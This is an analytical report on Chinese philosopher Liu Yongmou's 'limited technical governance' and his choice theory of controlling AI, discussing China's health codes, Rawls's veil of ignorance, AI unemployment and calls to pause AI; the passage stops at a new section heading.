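# Liu Yongmou's technological finitism and the case for limiting AI development

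## Who is Liu Yongmou, and what does he claim?

Liu Yongmou (刘永谋, born 1974) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a professor in the School of Philosophy at Renmin University of China in Beijing. He argues that technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), is useful but limited, and that people should develop it selectively and keep it under control. He does not call for a halt to AI, and he rejects philosophy that condemns technology as a whole. He thinks people's ability to control a technology depends on whether they have the will to do it and what they are prepared to give up.

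These views grew out of his work on technocracy, the doctrine that scientific knowledge and the people who have it should direct public affairs. Liu mostly writes of technical governance (技术治理), which means running society by scientific and technical means to make it more efficient. AI came into his work largely as the newest of those means.

### Career and main texts

Liu and Tan Taicheng, a lecturer at Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture, give a short history of technical governance in *数字治理的认知重构与行动导向* (roughly, "Rethinking and Redirecting Digital Governance") (2023). They begin with Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who pictured the state as an artificial body, then move to the French engineers who promoted standard metric measures in the eighteenth century, and on to official statistics, big data and the smart city. They connect these through what they call computational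 rationality (计算理性), the habit of knowing and managing a society through measurement and calculation. They want to constrain that habit without abolishing it. They acknowledge a major grant from China's National Social Science Fund for a project on the theoretical problems of modern technical governance.

Liu treats the subject most fully in his book *General Theory of Technical Governance* (技术治理通论), which Peking University Press published in 2023. Liu and Tan take their definition of the limited view from it. On that definition, technology raises efficiency in certain fields, for certain problems and on certain occasions, and governments should use technical means there first and as far as they can. But science and technology are limited, so governing by them is limited too, and officials and "social engineers" have to keep this in mind. Society should use technocracy effectively and also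 control it effectively. The definition treats technical means as valuable tools for efficiency, but not as truth to be revered.

That view is more favourable to technocracy than the word "limited" suggests, because it favours using technical means by default and only then sets limits on them.

Liu also wants philosophers of technology to do more practical work. In *أخلاقيات التكنولوجيا* ("The Ethics of Technology"), an essay translated into Arabic by Nawaf al-Ahmari, he worries that they face what he half-jokingly calls unemployment, because economists, lawyers and media scholars, who have more money and influence, have taken up questions that once belonged to a small specialism. He proposes a practical philosophy of technology, whose practitioners would learn in depth how new technologies work and then make recommendations that somebody could carry out, preferably after fieldwork with engineers,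 policymakers and the public. He would rather they did this than return to old topics such as subjectivity.

The main texts, in order, are these:

- **2022.** An article on pseudo-technical governance (伪技术治理), Liu's term for the pursuit of power or private interest under the name of science and technology.
- **2023.** *General Theory of Technical Governance*, along with an article on "AI unemployment" among young people, which Liu wrote with Peng Jiafeng.
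- **Probably 2023.** The essay on the ethics of technology, which sets out his choice theory of technological control. Liu mentions there, as recent, an article on the ethics of algorithms that he and Tan published that year.
- **August 2023.** The paper with Tan, which applies the limited view to digital governance. Its main case is the health codes that Chinese authorities used to trace contacts during an epidemic, and it ends with ChatGPT.
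- **2024.** Liu and Li (2024), in *有限技术治理的理论建构与时代意蕴* ("The Theoretical Construction and Contemporary Significance of Limited Technical Governance"), turn the view into a theory with stated principles, among them humility about science and a preference for piecemeal reform.
- **2026.** Liu and Wang (2026), in *超级治理的超级隐忧* ("The Super Concerns of Super Governance"), consider a society that runs entirely under the governance of a superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans in every respect. By this time Liu also belongs to Renmin's institute for AI governance.

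The 2026 article follows directly from the older work. Technocrats have long hoped to model a society well enough to run it, and a superintelligent governor would be the extreme case of that hope. Liu and Wang argue that a social simulator cannot distinguish a society's actual state from its ideal state or fully reduce human behaviour to functions, an objection that would apply to any technocrat.

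### The name of the position

This report uses "technological finitism" (有限技术主义, also rendered "limited technologism") as a name for the position set out across these texts. The term is unrelated to finitism in mathematics; the Chinese word 有限 means limited or finite. Liu's own terms in the texts are narrower. With Tan he writes of 有限技治观, a limited view of technical governance, and of 有限技术治理, which Liu and Li translate as "Limited Technical Governance". In the essay he writes of a choice theory of technological control.

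These terms cover two different claims. Limited technical governance concerns how far technical means can order a society, while the choice theory concerns whether people can steer technology itself. Someone could accept one and reject the other, for example by thinking that algorithms govern people badly but that nobody can stop their spread. Liu holds both, and the broader label is useful mainly for grouping them. They do not form a single finished doctrine, since he developed them in separate texts and for different purposes.

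### What the thesis asks for

Liu advises his colleagues to give up what he calls total critique, by which he means a complete refusal of technology. He associates this stance with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and finds it both mistaken and unacceptable, partly for practical reasons. Given China's present situation and the growing technological rivalry between countries, he is sure that generative AI will continue to develop, so he thinks the useful question is how to make its development more ethical and more acceptable to society. China's official position also leaves little room for refusal. Qiushi (2026), the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, describes AI as a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution.

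Although Liu favors limiting AI, he writes in the essay that it is a mistake to think the ethics of technology consists in stopping technology from doing this or that. He cites a remark by Duan Weiwen, another Chinese philosopher of technology, that the task is less to bring technology into ethics than to bring ethics into technology. Read strictly, this would rule out much of what people ordinarily mean by a limit, such as a city forbidding its police to use face recognition.

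Liu takes a firmer position on limits in his paper with Tan. They hold that digital governance has a proper range, beyond which it becomes manipulation and violates people's basic rights. They do not draw the line in advance, because it depends on the aim and the means in each case. Liu therefore accepts limits on use but opposes prohibition as the general method, especially when it comes before any decision about where a technology should go.

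Liu and Tan mention a joint appeal on foreign social media against the disorderly expansion of ChatGPT, and their references include a Beijing newspaper comment from 30 March 2023 on whether a call by a thousand experts could pause its development. They object that simply blocking such systems ignores the more important question of what direction digital governance should take. They also argue that the appeal wrongly assumes technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change by itself. This second objection is hard to follow, because people who sign an appeal to stop a technology presumably believe that somebody can stop it, which is close to what Liu believes.

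Liu also rejects unlimited development. Some writers hold that humans and machines evolve together, and a few of them would accept human extinction as the outcome. Liu finds this absurd. He writes that the purpose of scientific progress has never been to destroy human beings, and that nobody would be left to look after their civilisation and values. He argues that people should choose strategies that secure their own welfare as humans and machines evolve, and should remain dominant even in a society full of robots. They have to choose without knowing what AI will become, a predicament he calls the new veil of ignorance.

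### Tools, autonomy and design

A long-standing dispute in the philosophy of technology underlies all this. Instrumentalists see technology as a tool that people direct. In *Taking a hammer*, a review of Marcus Smith's book *Techno*, the critic Richard King gives the usual example of a hammer, which can drive in a nail or kill a neighbour. On the instrumental view, only the action matters. King regrets that this view remains dominant and would like to see a revival of the tradition that criticised it, in which he includes the American political theorist Langdon Winner.

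Winner is also Liu's example of the opposite camp, which holds the autonomy thesis, the view that technology develops by a logic of its own that people cannot fully direct. According to Liu, anyone can see that a simple technology is a tool, but as it grows more complex, individuals can no longer understand or control it, and many conclude that it has a life of its own. He sorts machines into four historical stages (hand tools, mechanical machines, automatic machines and intelligent machines), and his explanation implies that the autonomy thesis should gain supporters as the last stage matures.

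Liu objects to the thesis that technology is autonomous because it leads people to ask where technology is taking them, and they then slide easily into believing that they have already lost control. This is a reason to dislike the thesis, but it isn't evidence that the thesis is false. Liu seems to know this, because he says that instrumentalism and its rivals are philosophical conceptions that no experiment or observation could confirm or refute.

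Liu places Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher known for his critical theory of technology, between the two camps. As Liu reports it, Feenberg proposes looking at design, where technical and social elements come together and shape each other. According to *Towards a Critical Theory of the Technosystem*, a review in the journal *Jus Cogens*, Feenberg's 2017 book *Technosystem* shows that instrumental reason needs a value judgement when people put it into practice. For example, an engineer trying to build the most efficient device still has to decide what the device is for and whom it should serve.

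Liu explains the idea with bicycles. The ones he remembers from childhood carried people and goods, so they were sturdy and had a basket and a rear seat. Many bicycles now are made for sport or outings, and these are sleeker and faster. Shared public bicycles take riders the short distance between home and the metro station, the "last kilometre" of a journey, so their design is simple. The technical elements are much the same in all of them, but each design serves a different social purpose.

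The bicycle example illustrates Feenberg's point well, but it gives Liu less support than he needs. By Liu's own account, everybody recognises simple machines like the bicycle as tools, while the autonomy thesis is most persuasive for systems that no single person understands. The example also involves no refusal, since different users got different bicycles and nobody had to go without anything. It supports the claim that people can steer a technology by redesigning it, but offers little evidence about whether they can hold one back.

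Chinese philosophers had worked on these questions well before Liu Yongmou wrote about AI. In his history of the philosophy of technology in China, *中国技术哲学的历史发展与现实理据*, Liu Baojie (2026) dates the field's establishment as a discipline to a 1985 conference in Chengdu. Two of its founders, Chen Changshu and Yuan Deyu, published *On Technological Choice* (技术选择论) in 1991. A later series of doctoral monographs from Northeastern University in Shenyang includes volumes on the controllability of technology, the autonomy thesis and Feenberg. Liu Baojie adds that recent scholars have returned to Marx to get past the opposition between determinism and social constructivism, the view that social forces shape technology.

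Liu Yongmou draws on both instrumentalism and determinism, but his texts are inconsistent about where he stands between them. The English abstract of the paper with Tan presents the limited view as a critical integration of the two, and explicitly not as a compromise. In the essay, however, Liu counts Marx as an instrumentalist, at least as Chinese scholars read him, and describes his own choice theory as essentially a Marxist view of technology as a tool for building socialism with Chinese characteristics. Liu and Tan also call determinism wrong, while in the essay Liu treats such questions as beyond proof. Perhaps they mean that determinism is a bad guide to action. Judging by the essay, Liu is an instrumentalist who has taken the determinists' worries seriously.

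Liu's own contribution is to argue that the dispute between instrumentalism and the autonomy thesis is really about whether people can control technology. In his view, the answer depends on human choices and can't be found by studying technology. It depends on whether people have the will and courage to control technology's development and, more importantly for Liu, on what they are willing to sacrifice for that control.

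The dispute continues, and not everyone who denies that AI is autonomous draws Liu's conclusions. Cugurullo (2026), a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, also treats uncontrollable AI as a myth in *人工智能的隐晦政治*, the Chinese translation of his Marxist critique. He argues that a few powerful interests already control AI through undemocratic political processes, and that citizens should be able to steer its development or prevent it from the start. His argument focuses on who gets to decide, while Liu's choice theory concerns what "we" are willing to give up.

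## How does limited technical governance work?

Before Liu wrote about limits on AI, he worked out his view of limits by considering officials who use statistics, software and expert advice to run a society. Under the definition that Liu and Tan quote from page 515 of *General Theory of Technical Governance*, these officials should treat technical means "not as truth to revere but as tools of efficiency to value".

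An official who treats a forecast as true has no reason to weigh it against anything else. If she treats it as a tool, she has to ask what it is for and whether it works in the case at hand, and she can choose not to use it. But efficiency has to be judged against a purpose, and Liu specifies that purpose only by saying that technical means should benefit society.

Liu explained the Chinese background to his preference for technical means in a 2016 English essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, *The Benefits of Technocracy in China*. He blamed the disaster of the Great Leap Forward (1958–1961) on a failure to heed expertise, especially about farming, and complained that officials still rose through loyalty and personal ties. He conceded that making administration more scientific could go too far, but thought that doing without science would cause more and worse problems. He also pointed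 out that democracies willingly hand power to experts in particular fields, such as medicine and civil engineering, and called these arrangements "limited or sectoral technocracies". On this view, every modern government is already partly technocratic, and the difficulty is keeping the technocracy limited.

### The four principles

Liu and Li base the theory on four principles: humility about science and technology, limited tools, piecemeal social engineering, and open, inclusive values. Liu's other texts give a fair idea of what an official would have to do to follow each one.

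Humility is needed because an algorithm is a simplified model of reality, and its results are often uncertain. Liu and Tan reject the assumption that collecting more data always produces more knowledge. They add that some of what a public health expert knows from experience is hard to quantify fully. Their main example, taken from a study by Engelmann and colleagues, is the reception of epidemic models in Britain. The government at first regarded the modelling as speculative, and when the models missed the peak of infections, policymakers used the error to defend their inaction. Public anxiety grew, experts revised the models, and the government announced a lockdown. The press and the public accepted the models' results as grounds for intervening only after this. Liu and Tan conclude that statistical models are never neutral in public life. The example is a little weaker than they suggest,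 since people may have trusted the revised models partly because they were better.

The principle of limited tools concerns how officials use an algorithm's results. Liu and Tan write that even an algorithm's best analysis is necessary but not sufficient for a decision. An official who relies on it alone may overlook other circumstances or use it to avoid responsibility. They describe officials who leave data collection to software and then blame the device or the latest upgrade when something goes wrong. They also warn that offices gather a lot of useless information, which costs money to manage and slows their work. "Necessary" seems too strong, since officials made decisions long before they had algorithms and sometimes still have to decide without them, but it fits Liu's preference for using technical means first.

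Piecemeal social engineering comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasted it with utopian engineering, in which reformers rebuild everything to match a blueprint of the ideal society. The piecemeal reformer tries to reduce a particular evil. Popper favored this approach partly because people can see and correct the mistake when a small reform goes wrong, but after a total reconstruction nobody can tell which change had which effect.

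Liu took up the idea in the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay, where he contrasted moderate technocrats, who introduce suitable reforms and then assess them on the evidence, with radical technocrats, who try to re-engineer the human condition. He held the radicals responsible for the tragedies of centralised planning and large-scale social engineering. So the principle rules out redesigning a whole society from a single plan, however good the science behind it appears. In digital governance it means starting small. Liu and Tan want designers and managers to estimate a system's benefits and risks before they deploy it widely, and they cite a 2022 article in which Liu and Li described a move from "big design" to "small design".

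Piecemeal reform limits the size of each step and requires someone to check the result, but it doesn't limit how far a series of small steps can go. The health codes later showed how easily one modest extension can follow another.

The fourth principle, open and inclusive values, is the least definite. Liu and Tan come nearest to it when they discuss smart cities, where they want the public to help design and run the systems and the technology to spread wealth and opportunity more equally. The principle looks like a correction of technocracy as critics have usually described it. Liu's 2016 essay lists the traits that the political scientist Robert Putnam found in the technocratic mentality in 1977, including little sympathy for the openness and equality of democracy and no concern for distributive justice. Liu's version drops both traits, at least as stated. He still does not advocate electoral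 democracy. In the same essay he preferred a soft technocracy for China to Western proposals that emphasise only democratic institutions, and Liu and Li present their theory as following Marxism and serving the modernisation of the Chinese state.

### The three measures

Liu and Li add that governments should guard against pseudo-technical governance, keep counter-governance under control, and improve the institutions of what they call re-governance (再治理).

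In his 2022 article, Liu described pseudo-technical governance as pursuing private interest or power, whereas genuine technical governance aims to make society more efficient. He had already warned in his 2016 essay that engineers and economists in office may use the authority of their expertise to push policies that aren't simply technical and to protect their own political interests.

Pseudo-technical governance differs from excessive governance (过度治理), in which officials may sincerely pursue a public aim but take the means too far. The two can look identical from outside, because a resident who receives an order based on data usually can't tell whether the office behind it is overzealous or has something to gain. Liu and Tan attribute excessive governance mainly to this information gap between officials and the public and to poor institutional design. To close the gap, they recommend better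 public services, such as online centres with simpler procedures. This is disappointing, because simpler paperwork does not tell people why an office wants their data.

Counter-governance is people resisting, evading or sabotaging the systems that govern them. Liu and Tan expect some of it no matter where a government sets the limits of privacy, and they say that in digital governance, officials must understand and tolerate it as well as control it. They draw on Andrew Feenberg's view that the development and use of a technology remain open, so the public can still shape a system after officials have launched it. They also say that resistance grows when governance exceeds what people will bear. If so, officials can sometimes reduce counter-governance by asking less of people.

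The third measure, re-governance, means governing the governance itself (the character 再 means "again"). Its clearest use is in the 2026 article on superintelligence, where Liu and Wang argue that a society run by a superintelligent AI would have to subject that rule to re-governance, and that the key would be to regulate the AI's developers. Re-governance therefore targets the people who build and operate the means of control, while ordinary technical governance targets the population. Liu and Tan do not use the term in their paper, but they similarly demand that institutions restrain both officials and technical experts.

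Re-governance is easier to picture when the state regulates a private company than when it runs the system itself, because a government that operates the technology also writes the rules for operating it. China's health codes were an example of a state-run system, although companies helped build them.

### The health codes

Liu and Tan explain how the codes traced contacts during the COVID-19 pandemic. People scanned a code when they entered certain places, and the program uploaded each scan to a server. When the authorities found an infected person, the program reconstructed where that person had been and identified everyone who had been in the same place at the same time. The department in charge then assigned those contacts a level of risk, shown as a red, yellow or green code.

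The system typically drew on four kinds of data:

- personal details, including name, identity number and telephone number
- daily health reports, such as temperature, symptoms and contact with high-risk people
- the record of places visited
- test results and vaccinations

People had to show a code to travel, and communities, companies and schools also checked it. Local offices could tell a contact to isolate at home, and that person's code went back to normal only after officials reviewed the case.

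Liu and Tan regard the tracing itself as a proper use of digital governance. Earlier methods required large numbers of staff, wasted resources and could not keep up with people's movements. The codes let disease control staff concentrate on the people and areas most at risk. Liu and Tan also cite a 2020 Chinese survey in which more than 90 per cent of respondents wanted such technology used more in areas like health, transport and city management, despite problems with data security and false entries. Because the survey was early, it gives little indication of how people felt after living with the codes for longer.

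Another design might have needed less information. Liu and Tan mention a Singapore government app that used Bluetooth to measure how close people were and collected no location data. They don't judge the Chinese codes against it, though the comparison would have helped, because an office can't misuse data it never collected.

The health codes became a problem when some local departments broke the rules for using them, which made daily life harder and drew wide public criticism. Liu and Tan see both excessive and pseudo-technical governance in this misuse, but they don't say which incidents were which. Governance was excessive if an office used the codes for disease control but imposed needless restrictions. It was pseudo-technical if the office used a code for some purpose of its own, because it had then abandoned the aim that justified the code.

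The format then spread to other subjects. Local authorities produced "civility codes" (文明码) and "teacher-ethics codes" (师德码), which covered people's conduct rather than their exposure to infection. Liu and Tan quote the legal scholar Guo Chunzhen, who saw a slippery slope in this and attributed it partly to local governments' wish to simplify their work. Liu and Tan would accept a civility code as an innovation if officials used it to improve public services, and they object only when it goes beyond a certain boundary and expands official power. The obvious stricter limit would be to confine the codes to their original purpose, since the emergency that justified tracing contacts gives no reason to grade manners.

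Some of the people under these controls also broke the rules, making imitation codes to escape the restrictions. These worked offline and copied the moving display of the real ones. Liu and Tan note that this violated the rules on information security and epidemic control. They don't defend it, but they discuss it alongside the danger of officials going beyond what the public will tolerate, which they say leads to inefficiency, foot-dragging, sabotage and useless data. Forged codes also undermine contact tracing, because a tracing program can't find a contact whose visits it never recorded.

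### Where governance becomes manipulation

Liu and Tan use this experience to suggest three directions for action. The first is closer cooperation between digital experts, governance experts and working administrators. Digital experts understand what the technology does, governance experts know the theoretical problems of governing people, and administrators know local conditions. A health code designed by only one of these groups would probably miss something the others could have pointed out.

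Liu and Tan also want to limit the power of both officials and experts. They blame most excessive governance on officials with uncontrolled power, such as village and neighbourhood staff who cited administrative orders to justify rough treatment during epidemic checks. They argue that experts have their own interests in a crisis and are ignorant of much outside their field, so too much power can lead them to make reckless decisions or seek private gain.

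The last direction is to separate governance from manipulation. Liu and Tan draw no line between the two in advance, so people have to judge each case calmly and cautiously in its social context.

Liu and Tan do offer one hint of a general test. They write that governance usually deals with people as groups or as a statistical population, and does not aim to control a single person's behaviour precisely. Taken strictly, this would rule out the health codes, which gave a colour to each named individual, yet Liu and Tan approve of contact tracing. In their conclusion they also place moderate control and the reshaping of individual behaviour within the normal range of digital governance. So even on their own view, the remark about populations can't be a firm boundary.

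Liu and Tan also raise a case that they don't settle. An American company has marketed a chatbot that searches employees' language for signs of sexual harassment and, the company says, helps managers make fair decisions. Liu and Tan are plainly uneasy about such tools for reading emotion at work, and compare them to phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. But they leave the larger question for later and repeat that governance and manipulation need to be separated.

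Judging in context makes sense because the same record of someone's movements may help to stop an epidemic one month and serve no public purpose the next. A fixed list of banned tools would treat both cases the same. Liu and Tan also call for prompt legal rules on the collection of personal data, so they do not leave everything to discretion. They think the hard part of ethical governance is getting people to apply agreed principles, such as keeping a measure in proportion to its aim.

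Popper's method, however, requires officials to judge a reform on the evidence, so they have to say beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise they can call almost any result a success. Liu and Tan set no such test for the civility codes and name no body with the authority to withdraw one. A city that wanted to keep its code could describe it as a better public service, and critics would have to argue with the officials who introduced it.

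## Why does Liu think AI should be developed selectively?

A city that introduces a civility code can watch what the code does and withdraw it. Nobody can inspect the AI of twenty years from now, yet governments and companies are already making decisions that will shape it. Liu builds his case about AI on this difficulty in his essay on the ethics of technology, where he presents the choice theory of technological control. He scatters the steps of the argument over several parts of the essay. In order, they run as follows:

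1. People do not know what AI will become or how it will live alongside them, but they have to make decisions about it anyway.
2. Instrumentalism and the autonomy thesis give opposite accounts of technology. Both are philosophical conceptions, so no experiment or observation can decide between them.
3. The practical question underneath their dispute is whether people can control technology.
4. Studying the technology will not answer that question. The answer depends on whether people have the will and courage to take control, and above all on what they would sacrifice for it.
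5. People should therefore choose strategies that secure their own welfare as machines develop, and should keep the upper hand.

The first four steps do not imply the fifth, because someone could accept all four and still choose to build everything or nothing. To conclude that AI should be developed selectively, Liu also needs the premise that human welfare is the right standard, and a reason to think that choosing between technologies serves human welfare better than refusing them all.

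### The new veil of ignorance

Liu compares humanity to a blind man feeling an elephant, because people cannot yet tell what form and abilities future AI will have, how it will coexist with them, what social changes it will bring, or whether its tendencies will be good or bad. He connects this uncertainty to the "alterity relation" described by Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, in which a person deals with a device as if it were another being. Ihde considered devices only quasi-others. Liu thinks that intelligent machines are becoming something close to a complete other, independent of humans, and that this makes the future of the relationship hard to foresee.

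The phrase "veil of ignorance" comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whom Liu does not name. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. In Liu's loose version, people meet to set up a state that will end the violence among them. He suggests that a person who might turn out to belong to one of the weakest groups has a reason to support a system that protects those groups.

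Rawls deliberately keeps his choosers from knowing their class, their talents or their idea of a good life, so that they cannot tailor the rules to suit themselves. They do know the general facts about how societies, economies and human minds work. Behind Liu's veil, a chip maker, a translator and a defence minister all know who they are but lack general knowledge of what AI will do. This does not make them impartial, because a company that expects to profit from AI can still press for rules in its favour, however little it knows about the long run.

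So although Liu uses Rawls's metaphor of the veil, it does not lead to Rawls's conclusion. Rawls's veil is meant to produce principles everyone could accept as fair, while Liu's supports at most some degree of caution, and Liu does not say how much.

Rawls discussed a rule for choosing under ignorance that might fill this gap. The maximin rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls thought it made sense only in unusual conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and faces some options with outcomes that nobody could accept. AI as Liu describes it seems to meet the first condition and, because he thinks human extinction is possible, the third. The second is doubtful, since people who hope AI will cure diseases care a great deal about the gains. If the rule did apply, it would probably mean not building the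 most advanced AI. Liu rejects that kind of refusal, so he needs another way to weigh unknown losses against unknown gains, and he doesn't give one in the essay.

The new veil also lifts over time, because people learn about AI by building and using it. This supports Liu's preference for piecemeal reform, since small steps let people learn before they commit themselves. But the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can foresee a technology's effects while it is young and easy to change, and that once the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive. Liu and Tan give a small example of how a technology becomes harder to change. When demand for online work and study surged during the pandemic, the video service Tencent Meeting kept adjusting what it offered and introduced paid memberships, while people came to depend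 increasingly on such services. A school would have lost little by turning down the service at the start, but a lot by giving it up after moving its classes online.

### Co-evolution and extinction

Liu sorts opinions about humans and AI into three groups, by whether they expect harmony, hostility or cooperation. He treats harmony and hostility as the old dispute between instrumentalism and the autonomy thesis. The new veil matters for cooperation, because people have to cooperate with something whose nature they do not know.

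Many who write about human-machine cooperation say that humans and machines evolve together. Liu finds the idea logical and agrees that this will continue, but he objects to its standpoint, which he describes as generally scientific and philosophical and beyond immediate reality. From that standpoint, human extinction looks like one more event in a long history, but people who have to decide what to build next year can't see themselves that way.

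Liu's direct arguments against accepting extinction are uneven. His appeal to the purpose of science is of little use for predicting what will happen or judging it, because technologies often have effects that nobody intended. He also worries that nobody would remain to look after human civilisation, but some writers think machines could do so. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and expected them to carry on what humans began. Liu's argument depends on human civilisation needing human keepers, but he doesn't explain why it does.

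Liu's better argument is that this kind of co-evolution theory restates the autonomy thesis. Those who would accept extinction believe technology is heading there and conclude that people should accept it too. But even if extinction is likely, that is no reason to welcome it, and people who expect it can still work to prevent it. This reply holds whether or not technology is autonomous.

Liu's demand that humans keep the upper hand is harder to reconcile with his account of what a human is. He thinks that in a society full of robots nobody could distinguish humans from machines by definition, since philosophers have failed for thousands of years to say what a human being is. He suggests that a human being is the embodiment of uncertainty. He regards the line between humans and machines as a statement of value, meaning that nobody may treat a person as a machine. He adds that people should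 not treat robots as mere machines either, and that talk of robot rights, like talk of human rights, is fundamentally about relations between people that machines mediate.

On that account, a rule about how to treat a robot is a rule about what people owe one another, and humans can claim authority over machines without first proving that humans and machines differ in kind. The problem of distinguishing them returns if people and machines merge, which Liu also thinks has begun. Somebody would then have to decide who counts as human and should therefore keep control.

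### Will, sacrifice and the smartphone

Liu explains the fourth step with the example of the smartphone. It is so enjoyable that it leads to addiction, and some people even wonder why they need a partner when the phone is more fun. He says controlling the addiction means controlling the sensory stimulation the phone produces.

Controlling the phone therefore only means limiting the flow of videos, games and alerts. The owner can still make calls or look at a map. She gives up pleasure, along with some convenience if she turns off alerts that are occasionally useful. Liu doesn't list these losses himself, but pleasure must be the main one, because he explains the addiction by how enjoyable the phone is. On his theory, when she says that she can't control her phone, she has found these losses too great.

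The example makes the theory easier to believe, because it shows that control needn't mean going without a technology. It also exposes a weakness, since the theory relies on the will to provide control and addiction damages the will. Liu had made a similar point about two years earlier, at a Beijing bookshop event for *Technology Is Sick, But I Have No Cure* (技术有病，我没药), a book he wrote with three other philosophers. According to the Berggruen Institute's account of the event, *Is Technology a “Smart” Drug?* (2021), he argued that obsession with technology leaves people exhausted and passive without their noticing, and that technology has begun to take part in the design of human bodies and minds. He wanted people to say goodbye to "technological supremacy", but he admitted that nobody knows how to live with technology properly. If technology can shape what people want, their will to control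 it may be weakest when they most need to use it.

The claim about sacrifice is also hard to test. Whenever a society tries to control a technology and fails, a defender of the theory can reply that it would have succeeded had it been willing to give up more. Liu could avoid this by claiming only that will and sacrifice are necessary for control. That weaker claim is plausible, and it allows for cases in which determined people sacrifice a great deal and still fail, perhaps because they don't understand the system they are trying to control. But then whether we can control a technology depends partly on the technology itself, and step 4 is too strong.

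The phone's owner also bears both the harm and the benefit herself. With AI, one group may bear the loss while another gains, so it matters who "we" are. Liu and Tan quote the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, whose remark fits this situation better than their essay does. He wrote in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that whether anyone blocks a technology that replaces workers depends on who stands to benefit and on how society distributes political power. In Frey's account, employers, workers and governments have no single will, and each has something different to lose. Rivalry between countries repeats the problem on a larger scale.

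### Steering instead of prohibition

Liu's preference for guiding generative AI rather than imposing prohibitions on it is odd in an essay that proposes a theory of technological control. His remarks on method partly explain it. He and Tan divide research on the ethics of algorithms into three models. The normative model applies moral standards to control how AI develops, the structural model studies how its subject is built and what it does, and the critical model reflects philosophically and usually finds fault with what exists. Liu would combine all three in China. Since he accepts standards that control AI, his objection must be to people who reduce ethics to prohibition.

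Steering may be enough when a designer can remove the harm and keep the product, as with a phone that sends fewer alerts, but not when the harm comes from the very thing the product is for. Liu's own demand that humans stay dominant requires a prohibition, because a society that means to stay in control has to refuse to give a machine final authority over it, whatever the benefits. The choice theory also supports prohibition, since it makes sacrifice the most important part of control, and people who steer a technology without ever rejecting any of it sacrifice very little.

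This makes Liu's hostility to appeals against ChatGPT harder to understand. By his own theory, people who ask for a pause are willing to accept delay in exchange for control. Liu and Tan themselves say the appeal opposed ChatGPT's "disorderly expansion", a phrase that seems to allow for an orderly one.

The best-known appeal of that period was the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It asked AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released, and to use that time to develop shared safety protocols with independent experts. The signatories wanted the pause to allow time for deciding where AI should go, so Liu and Tan's complaint that such appeals neglect this question does not apply to them.

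The charge of technological determinism is a little more plausible if read generously. A person may believe that humans can stop a technology before its release but can't change its effects afterwards. Liu and Tan could answer that the effects of the health codes varied with how local offices used them. But someone can want a pause without holding that belief. Liu's other reason, the rivalry between countries, is a stronger argument against a pause because it concerns what a country would lose by pausing and whether its competitors would pause too, and doesn't depend on showing that the signatories are determinists.

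### AI unemployment and other proposals

Liu's clearest worry about AI's near-term effects is "AI unemployment", a term he and Peng Jiafeng used in their 2023 article on young people. Liu and Tan take up the idea in their paper, writing that as ChatGPT improves, technology with much better reasoning and background knowledge will replace most of the work in every occupation. They expect trouble unless society designs institutions for this beforehand. They think that handling the loss of work badly could produce counter-governance, pseudo-technical governance and excessive governance.

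Liu and Tan's remedy is to prepare society for the technology. They do not suggest that governments reserve certain jobs for people or slow the spread of systems that replace workers, although either would be a selective limit in the ordinary sense. They also do not specify what the new institutions would be.

Rawls's original veil of ignorance is more useful here than Liu's new one. A student choosing a degree does not know whether AI will take over the occupation it leads to, so she has a reason to support help for people who lose their jobs, in case she becomes one of them. This reasoning is weaker for people who own shares in AI companies, because they have a better idea of whether they will gain or lose from AI.

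Three other Chinese scholars, Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026), have since recommended a planned reduction in statutory working hours. In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* (roughly, "AI's Self-Learning Ability, Employment Shocks and Statutory Working Hours"), they argue that AI differs from earlier automation and industrial robots because it can learn by itself. They add this ability to a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats production as a set of tasks that either workers or machines can perform. With self-learning included, the model predicts a harsher effect on employment, and unemployment and the gap between high and low incomes may both grow. They argue, on theoretical grounds, that shorter hours would serve both efficiency and fairness. Like Liu and Tan, they would change the rules of work and let the technology develop, but their proposal is more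 definite, and a government could put it into law.

Near the end of the essay, Liu asks what his choice theory recommends in practice and says that it may need further development. He also announces a related article on humans and machines for *Global Media Journal*, published at Tsinghua University. His joint papers propose more specific measures, such as estimating risks before wide deployment and regulating superintelligence developers. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) listed him among the expert advisers to *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (roughly, "Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), a policy report from Fudan University in Shanghai. Yang was one of his co-authors on the 2021 book. Liu may not agree with everything in the report, so it is not a guide to his own proposals.

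Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, offer a basis for developing AI selectively in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (roughly, "What AI Can Become and What It Ought to Become"). They start from the premise that people should not do everything science and technology make possible. They argue that AI should leave human beings with a use and protect their natural instincts, and that it should not let a technological divide damage social justice or weaken culture by oversimplifying how people pass it on. To put this into practice, they propose an assessment before each decision, governance that adjusts as the technology changes, and a review at each stage.

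These criteria are still broad, and "natural instincts" is especially vague, but they give officials more guidance than Liu's standard of human welfare under human control. For example, an AI tutor and an AI system for sorting job applications would probably both meet Liu's standard. A ministry choosing which one to fund could use these criteria to ask whether each widens the technological divide or leaves people with less to do.

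## What objections does the case for limits face?

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of Liu's views on AI that names him. Most of the objections below come from the work of several scholars whose views conflict with his. Liu has answered some of these objections in his essays. For the rest, the best reply has to be reconstructed from what he says on other subjects.

### AI as an agent

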